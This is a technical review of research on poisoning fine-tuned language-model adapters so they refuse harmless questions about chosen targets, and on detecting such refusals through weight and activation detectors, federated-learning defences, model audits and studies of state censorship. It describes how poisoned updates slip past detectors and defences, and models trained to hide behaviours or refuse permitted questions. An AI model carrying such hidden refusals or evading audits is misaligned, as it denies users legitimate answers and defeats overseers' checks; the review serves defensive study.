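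The detector uses the changes that an adapter makes to two kinds of weight matrix in each of the model's attention layers, where the model combines information from different tokens. For Llama-2-7B, these changes form 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or just over a billion numbers. A neural network compresses them and classifies the adapter as clean or poisoned. In tests on adapters like those in its training data, it was right at least 98% of the time.

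Al Mamun and colleagues added some SAI adapters to the detector's poisoned training examples, retrained it, and tested it on 10 SAI adapters with other targets. It classified all 10 as clean but correctly identified the adapters they had poisoned by other methods.

The detector caught none of the ten adapters, but with so small a sample, its true detection rate could still be as high as about 28%. The poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 12%. At 0.1% the attack hardly works, so calling that adapter clean is barely a mistake. The misses at the high end are real failures, because there the model refuses about 90% of target questions.

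The paper doesn't report how many SAI adapters the researchers added to the training data. The result would be strong evidence that this detector can't learn to recognise SAI across targets if they added several hundred, but five in a library of 13,300 would have given the detector almost nothing to learn from.

Al Mamun and colleagues attribute the failure to how little SAI changes the weights, which fits their argument that refusals take less change to implant. Another possible explanation is that PEFTGuard mainly detects attacks it was trained on. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) trained it on one trigger attack at a time and tested it on others. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. PEFTGuard scored at least 0.996 on the attack it was trained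 on but averaged 0.815 on the others, with a low of 0.662.

Pitzalis and colleagues offer a lighter detector that summarises how concentrated each part of the weight change is instead of using every number. It averaged 0.872 in the same transfer tests. When the detectors were trained on three attacks and tested on a fourth, it averaged 0.943 and PEFTGuard 0.840, although PEFTGuard completed fewer than three training passes in the 24 hours allowed. The new detector scored only 0.635 on one left-out attack. On adapters made with an unfamiliar training method, it scored 0.263, so it tended to rank the clean ones as more suspicious. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test targeted refusals, so there is no evidence that their detector would find SAI.

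Targeted refusals may be especially hard to recognise from weights. Developers often include safety examples in fine-tuning data, so many clean adapters have also learned new refusals. Poisoned adapters differ in which prompts trigger the refusals, but the weights don't come with a description of what the developer wanted the model to refuse.

A better test would use a few hundred trained poisoned adapters, each with its clean baseline, hold out whole targets for testing, and report false alarms as well as detections. False alarms matter because most adapters are presumably clean. If one adapter in 1,000 is poisoned, a detector that catches every poisoned adapter but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones produces about ten false alarms for each correct detection.

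### Inspecting activations

Another kind of detector monitors a model's activations as it runs. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, look for abnormal activation patterns in each layer and report detection accuracies above 95% for several kinds of threat in most scenarios. Al Mamun and colleagues tested two versions of this approach on Llama2-7B, one using the strength of the activations and the other using the number of neurons that exceed a threshold. In both, a small neural network classifies each prompt as normal or abnormal.

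The detector was trained on 400 normal prompts and 400 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal prompts contained a trigger word, and the other half were questions about men that a poisoned model had learned to refuse. The detector was then tested on a model poisoned against the Democratic Party, using 100 normal prompts and 100 questions about the party that the model refused.

The detector caught triggered attacks with 98% to 100% accuracy, but its reported accuracy on SAI was only 5% to 13%. Taken literally, the SAI figures would be far worse than guessing, which gets about 50% on a balanced test. Reversing the detector's answers would then make it about 90% accurate.

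The F1 scores in the same table, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms, point to a different reading. If the detector catches *c* of the 100 refused prompts and wrongly flags *f* of the 100 normal ones, then

F1 = 2c / (c + f + 100)

The reported 9% is consistent with the detector catching 9 of the 100 refused prompts. With three false alarms, F1 would be 18/112, or 0.161, which matches the published value. If 9% were instead the share of all 200 prompts classified correctly, the detector would have been right on 18 prompts, and the closest possible F1 scores would be 0.157 and 0.165. The other three results fit the first reading equally well.

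| Version | Poisoning rate | Reported accuracy | Reported F1 | Implied false alarms in 100 | Implied overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation strength | 2% | 9% | 0.161 | 3 | 53% |
| Activation strength | 10% | 13% | 0.228 | 1 | 56% |
| Neuron count | 2% | 5% | 0.094 | 1 | 52% |
| Neuron count | 10% | 8% | 0.136 | 10 | 49% |

So "accuracy" here almost certainly means the share of refused prompts caught. The detector labeled nearly every prompt normal and did about as well as guessing overall. It still failed, but that doesn't mean the activations pointed to the wrong label.

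The test was also harder for SAI than for at least some of the triggered attacks. The only refusals labelled abnormal in training concerned men, so the detector was tested on implanted refusals about a topic absent from its training data. In one of the triggered attacks, by contrast, the test prompts contained the same trigger word as the training prompts. Al Mamun and colleagues attribute the failure to the topic being new to the detector.

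The choice of normal prompts may have made detection worse. Half of them came from safety data, which the model would normally refuse, so the detector learned to classify some refusals as normal and refusals about men as abnormal. It might then have classified a refusal about the Democratic Party as normal.

A fair test would first train the detector on some questions about the Democratic Party and test it on others, to check whether the signal exists. If the detector failed even on the same target, these activation measures would be the wrong ones to use. If it succeeded, the next step would be to train it on a dozen targets and test it on several new ones. The triggered attacks should be tested the same way, with triggers that did not appear in training.

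The test prompts need to include harmful requests that the model properly refuses and questions about the target that the poisoned model still answers. Otherwise, a detector could do well by recognising the topic, or by recognising any refusal, which the operator can already see in the reply. Researchers should also put the same questions to a clean baseline, where they should raise no alarm. They should set the acceptable false-alarm rate on separate data before the test, and report the share of implanted refusals the detector catches at that rate.

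### How averaging lets poison through

In each round of federated fine-tuning, the server usually averages the adapters that the participants send back, weighting each participant by its number of examples:

new shared adapter = Σ (nₖ / N) × adapter from participant k

Here nₖ is the number of examples that participant *k* used, and N is the total. A malicious participant with a tenth of the data therefore has a tenth of the weight.

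That sounds like too little to matter, but the effect builds up over the rounds. Let *x* be the strength of the implanted behaviour in the shared adapter, where 1 is the level to which the malicious participant trains it each time. If the honest participants do nothing to change it, each round gives

x(new) = 0.9x + 0.1

If *x* starts at zero, it reaches 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 0.96, after 30 rounds, which is how many Al Mamun and colleagues used. If honest training undoes a tenth of the behaviour in every round, *x* levels off at about 0.53. The model is simplified, and *x* is not a refusal rate, but it shows why a participant who always pushes in the same direction can have a large effect when hardly anyone else's data covers the topic.

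In the simulation, one such participant in ten was enough to bring targeted refusal to between 59% and 66%.

### Defences against malicious updates

Al Mamun and colleagues then tested four defences with two malicious participants in ten and the Democratic Party as the target. Two of the defences change how the server combines the updates. m-Krum keeps the updates closest to most of the others. FreqFed converts the updates into frequencies, as one might with a sound recording, groups them by their low frequencies and keeps the largest group. The other two defences try to find and remove suspicious updates. Mesas applies several statistical tests, and AlignIns compares the direction of each update with that of the previous round's combined update.

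In each cell of the table, the first number is for a participant that only poisons its data, and the second is for one that also changes its loss function.

| Defence | Targeted refusal rate (%) | Refusals on other topics (%) | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 / 98 | 13 / 2 | 4.20 / 4.18 | 92.5 / 90 |
| m-Krum | 92 / 96 | 11 / 2 | 4.17 / 4.14 | 91 / 89 |
| FreqFed | 94 / 97 | 10 / 3 | 4.21 / 4.18 | 91 / 89.5 |
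| Mesas | 93 / 96 | 8.5 / 5 | 4.18 / 4.17 | 90 / 87 |
| AlignIns | 91 / 94 | 7 / 4 | 4.25 / 4.21 | 88 / 85 |

The defences left targeted refusal between 91% and 97%, only 1 to 4 points lower than without a defence. If each rate comes from about 100 questions, as in the other experiments, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Al Mamun and colleagues state that the same defences stop triggered attacks and jailbreaks, but they publish no figures for this, so readers cannot rule out that the defences were badly set up.

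With poisoned data alone and no defence, the shared model also refused 13% of questions on other topics, which regular users would notice. When the attacker also changed the loss function, the rate was only 2% to 5%, so the more capable attacker is harder to notice. The paper gives no refusal rate on other topics for a federation without malicious participants, so some of these refusals may have other causes.

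The shared model's safety score also fell, from 95 without malicious participants to between 85 and 92.5 with them. If the score is the percentage of safe replies to 200 harmful prompts, a drop to 92.5 could be chance, but a drop to 85, which would mean unsafe replies rose from 5% to 15%, could not. Al Mamun and colleagues describe safety as preserved, which fits the best of these results but not the worst. Helpfulness stayed about the same, at 4.14 to 4.25 with malicious participants and 4.23 without them.

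One likely reason for the drop is that honest participants train on some safety examples and malicious ones do not. The defences may also have contributed, since the safety score was lower with a defence than without one in all eight cases. This would happen if the server discarded honest updates, along with their safety training, and kept poisoned ones. Each difference is small, and the paper doesn't report which updates the defences removed. Publishing that information would show directly whether they were excluding the wrong participants.

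### Why poisoned updates do not stand out

Al Mamun and colleagues measured how far each participant's adapter was from the previous round's shared adapter. Adapters poisoned with SAI were closer to the shared adapter than adapters from honest participants or from participants attempting a jailbreak. A defence that looks for unusually large changes would therefore be more likely to flag an honest participant than an SAI attacker.

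They take this as support for their view that refusals require less change than new answers. But once the shared model already refuses most questions about the Democratic Party, the malicious participants have little left to teach it, so their updates should be small whatever behaviour they were teaching. The malicious examples also cover only one subject, and the refusals share much of their wording. An honest participant has 500 examples on many subjects and probably keeps learning from them for longer.

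Comparing the distances in the first few rounds, before the shared model has learned to refuse, would help to separate these explanations. Adding an honest participant with equally repetitive examples, such as 500 similar questions about opening hours, would also help. If its updates were as small as the poisoned ones, the small distance would be a sign of repetitive data rather than of refusals, and treating unusually small updates as suspicious would also flag honest participants with narrow datasets.

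## Auditing a finished model for hidden refusals

An auditor who downloads an adapter usually can't read its training data, and the detectors that Al Mamun and colleagues tried on weights and activations missed SAI. The remaining option is to question the model. A targeted refusal is obvious once the auditor asks about the target, but they don't know in advance what it is.

### Random questions and the right questions

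Suppose that 0.1% of ordinary prompts touch the target and the model refuses 90% of those. The chance that 1,000 random prompts contain no implanted refusal is

(1 − 0.001 × 0.9)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.41

or about 41%. A hundred prompts on the right topic would produce about 90 refusals.

A single refusal about the target among 1,000 random prompts would also be easy to dismiss. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3.1-8B refused about five in every 1,000 harmless Wikipedia prompts, so one refusal about lawyers would not stand out. An auditor would need about 7,000 random prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least three refusals about the target.

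The table repeats the calculation for weaker attacks, using the refusal rates of the poisoned Llama2-7B.

| Poisoning rate | Targeted refusal rate | Chance that 1,000 random prompts contain no implanted refusal | Chance that ten questions about the target get at least two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 90% | 41% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 68% | 51% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 40% | 67% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 14% | 87% | 42% |

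### Sweeping through a list of candidates

An auditor who doesn't know the target can test a long list of candidates from categories such as ethnic groups, religions, political parties, companies, public institutions and occupations. The auditor asks the same ten questions about every candidate in a category, changing only the name. This is a large-scale version of paired prompts, in which each candidate is compared with the rest of its category.

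With 1,000 candidates, the first pass takes 10,000 replies. If the auditor flags every candidate that gets two or more refusals, and the model refuses 2% of ordinary harmless questions, chance alone will flag about 16 untargeted candidates. The auditor then asks both the suspect model and the clean baseline, or its closest substitute, 100 new questions about each flagged candidate and looks for a large excess gap. That adds about 3,400 replies. Most refusals come at the start of a reply, so the auditor can cut each reply off after a sentence or two. Writing good questions would probably take longer than running them.

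Some models treat groups differently even without poisoning, so sensitive subjects will produce more flags than this. Comparing the model with the baseline should remove most of the extra flags.

The sweep is much less likely to detect a narrow target, such as the Democratic Party's healthcare policy. If the ten questions about each party cover ten subjects, at most one is about healthcare, and one refusal isn't enough to flag the party. Asking ten questions about every combination of 1,000 candidates and 50 subjects would take 500,000 replies, and more if the refusal also depends on who is asking.

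CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) gives an idea of how many prompts an audit can take. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, 50 coding tasks and varied one line about who the code was for, such as a bank based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike tested 121 of the 225 possible combinations of organisation and place, running each task five times with each combination, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

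A sweep in one language can also miss refusals in another. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates in Russian, while Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic. Some of the replies counted as refusals in the study came from models that didn't know the person, so a sweep over any list of names can produce false alarms.

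### Getting the list from the model

The list is another weak point, because an auditor may never think of the right group. Rager and colleagues tried to get the topics from the model. Their crawler writes the start of the model's reply so that the model continues with a list of sensitive topics, then uses each topic to prompt for more. To check a topic, the model writes six requests about it and then responds to them. The crawler records the topic as refused if the model declines at least half of them.

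The crawler was tested on Tulu-3-8B, whose public safety data covers 36 topics. According to the abstract, it found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, though the counts by category add up to 30. Asking the model directly to list its forbidden topics found 28. But on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the crawler found the politically censored topics, which direct questions missed.

Nobody seems to have tried this on a model with poisoned refusals. The crawler starts from the idea of a sensitive topic, so it could plausibly reach a political party but is unlikely to reach gamers or lawyers. Its threshold would also tend to miss a model that refuses 40% of questions about the target.

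### AuditBench

A more general approach is to let another language model investigate. To test how well this works, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. They implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty that makes the model subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained four models for each behaviour, two on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. One model in each pair was trained more strongly against admitting the behaviour.

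The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses about what is wrong with it. A run succeeds if another model judges that any guess is right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus many forced openings | 51.6% |
| Chat plus many samples of the model writing the user's message | 53.2% |
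| Chat plus many samples of the model continuing plain text | 58.0% |

The gains came mainly from models trained on documents. On models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Those models are closer to SAI, which also trains on examples of the behaviour, but the match is still loose. Half of their training conversations showed the behaviour, while SAI needs only a few per cent, and SAI includes no training against confession, though a publisher could add some. The researchers tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and the averages appear to include those 12, so the tools may do slightly worse on new models.

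None of the 14 behaviours is a targeted refusal, but two come fairly close. One makes the model withhold information from users who might harm animals, and the investigator found it through ordinary chat in 60 of 64 runs. The other makes the model give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this one through chat, presumably because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic.

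The investigator found the hidden refusal by having the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model wrote users who mentioned working at Anthropic, so the investigator tried mentioning it too and saw the model respond differently. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on each of the two versions with weaker training against confession.

The same method might work on SAI. A model trained repeatedly on questions about men may produce such questions when made to generate the user's turn, and an auditor could count which groups come up more often than in the base model's output. But because SAI's training data can also contain matched questions about other groups, the counts might point only to gender in general, and the auditor would still have to ask the model about each gender.

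### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for a hidden behaviour by measuring how easily a model learns to show it openly. The auditor trains the suspect model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but updates only a small random share of the weights, typically between 3% and 25% of those in an adapter. The score is

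recovered elicitability = behaviour after training a share *p* of the weights / behaviour after training all of them

After training to elicit the behaviour, a model that already has it should score higher than a control model, because the training only has to bring it out. The comparison doesn't work if the auditor trains too few weights for either model to learn anything, or so many that both learn the behaviour.

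Kane and colleagues built five pairs of 8-billion-parameter models. In each pair, one model misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its replies, and the other never misbehaved. Ten kinds of attack meant to make the models admit the misbehaviour failed to distinguish the two models in a pair. Training 5% of the weights distinguished them in all five pairs, without using the instructions that triggered the misbehaviour.

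The method was then tested on smaller versions of the AuditBench models. Seven of the 13 showed their behaviour clearly enough to qualify, and the method distinguished all seven from the original Qwen3-14B. The model with a secret loyalty was among the six that didn't qualify. The training examples only had to resemble the hidden behaviour. For the model that opposed AI regulation, for instance, the examples dismissed internal safety checks.

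This second experiment has a weaker control than the first, in which both models in each pair had been fine-tuned. The original Qwen3-14B had none of the fine-tuning that the other models received, so part of the gap could come from fine-tuning in general.

Kane and colleagues did not test targeted refusal, and their method may not find it as easily. If almost any aligned model learns to refuse quickly, as Al Mamun and colleagues argue, the control would learn quickly too, and the gap might be small. The method also requires examples of the suspected behaviour, and an auditor who already suspects that a model refuses questions about lawyers can ask it ten of them, which is far less work than training it.

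The method would be more useful if it worked with general examples. An auditor could then train the suspect model and its clean baseline to refuse harmless questions on assorted subjects, and see whether the suspect model learns faster. A positive result would suggest that the model had learned such refusals before, even if their target were too narrow for a sweep to find. It wouldn't identify the target, because the method doesn't recover the context that triggers a behaviour. Kane and colleagues also give no rates for false alarms or missed cases, so a negative result couldn't rule out hidden refusals.

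### Models censored by their developers

The models in these tests are artificial, but some widely used models also refuse harmless questions about particular subjects, apparently because their developers trained them to. These widely used models are the closest real-world comparison for targeted refusal.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused far more often.

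| Model | Questions refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five non-Chinese models | 0% to 2.8% |

The Chinese models also gave generally shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. The groups differed less clearly in accuracy. About 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the 6% to 10% range of the non-Chinese models. BaiChuan's figure may look low because it rarely answered. If the percentage covers all replies, about a fifth of the answers it did give were completely wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

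Refusals can spread beyond politics in ways an auditor wouldn't predict. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

Seven of the nine models in this comparison date from 2023, and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o are from 2025, but the pattern has lasted. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but only 18% of requests critical of China. Compliance dropped by less than 10 points in ten of the 19 models it tested.

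CrowdStrike found refusals in nonpolitical work. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always wrote the code. It often drafted a detailed plan in its reasoning before declining. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so a filter on DeepSeek's own service can't have caused the refusals.

CrowdStrike's better-known result concerns the code that DeepSeek-R1 did write. Severe security flaws appeared in 19% of it normally and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This is weaker evidence because the 27.2% probably represents 68 of 250 replies, and across 121 contexts, chance alone could produce one or two increases of that size. CrowdStrike does report significant effects for several politically sensitive terms, but it acknowledges that these were fairly easy to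 anticipate. An auditor looking for poison couldn't anticipate the relevant terms as easily.

Researchers can also use censored models to test whether a model contains information that it leaves out of its answers. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, questioned two Qwen3 models on 12 topics censored in China, such as the Tiananmen protests. They chose 90 questions that a Qwen3 model tended to answer falsely, so the results don't measure how often these models answer falsely in general.

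Several methods got more of the truth out of the models, including having them continue plain text outside the chat format, putting 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the real one, and fine-tuning them on general examples of honesty. Over ten replies to each question, the share of relevant facts that the smaller model revealed rose from 26% to 73% after the honesty training. The training data contained nothing about the censored topics, so those facts must already have been in the model. Even fine-tuning on Alpaca made replies more truthful, much as unrelated training on cricket weakened SAI's refusals.

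Having the model write the user's message worked well in AuditBench but badly in the study by Casademunt and colleagues. However, the two studies used the method for different purposes. In AuditBench, it revealed the kind of user that the model treated differently, while Casademunt and colleagues tried to use it to extract suppressed facts.

An auditor can use these methods to rule out one innocent explanation for a refusal, that the model lacks the information. A model that declines to discuss a party's health policy but describes it accurately when continuing plain text has the information.

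### Telling developer policy from poisoning

From outside, refusals set by developer policy can look exactly like refusals implanted by third-party poisoning. The company that releases a model sets the policy, sometimes because the law requires it, whereas a poisoning attacker implants refusals without telling the people who deploy the model.

An auditor can start by checking whether refusals come from the model's weights or from its provider. *InfoOps Bench* found that Moonshot, the provider of the Kimi K3 model, blocked 55 of 200 China-critical prompts before the model could answer. Poisoned weights can't explain those blocks. If the refusals do come from the weights, the auditor can remove the fine-tuned adapter and repeat the prompts. Any refusals that remain were already in the base model, so the adapter's publisher isn't responsible for them.

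Refusals that disappear when an auditor removes the adapter must come from the fine-tuning, but they may not be the result of an attack. DeepSeek-R1-70B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its own larger model. Rager and colleagues found that it refuses questions on Chinese politics that the original Llama answers. An auditor who compared only those two models would see the same pattern that a poisoned fine-tune produces. A developer could also introduce such refusals accidentally by training on a censored model's replies without reading them.

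The pattern of refusals can also help distinguish a policy from an attack. Chinese rules issued in 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban, among other things, content that endangers national unity. Pan and Xu found high refusal rates in models from several unrelated companies, and a much smaller gap on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused least. This pattern fits a policy better than an attack, but Pan and Xu caution that they haven't shown the rules caused the refusals. ChatGLM's academic origins, for example, could also explain its lower rate.

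A developer's general caution can obscure the pattern, so an auditor should measure it separately. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) does this by comparing four Chinese and four American models on 58 political and 58 non-political harmful prompts of similar severity. It measures how much larger the refusal gap between the two groups of models is on the political prompts than on the non-political ones. Eight models can be divided into two labelled groups of four in only 70 ways, so even the clearest possible result would have about a 1.4% probability of arising by chance.

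A refusal is more suspicious if no law, published policy or stated purpose of the model explains it, especially if it covers one party but not its rivals. This doesn't prove poisoning, because badly chosen safety examples could have the same effect. An attacker could also pick a target that policy would plausibly cover, so a refusal that seems to follow policy may still be planted.

The training data would be much better evidence than the finished model, and Rager and colleagues note that without it an auditor can't tell deliberate refusals from accidental ones. If the data contained refusals to questions about one group and proper answers to matching questions about other groups, that would suggest someone wanted the model to refuse only questions about the first group. If retraining without the suspect examples removed the refusals, that would confirm the examples caused them. To find out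 who added the examples, and whether the developer knew, an investigator would also need records of who supplied and approved each file.
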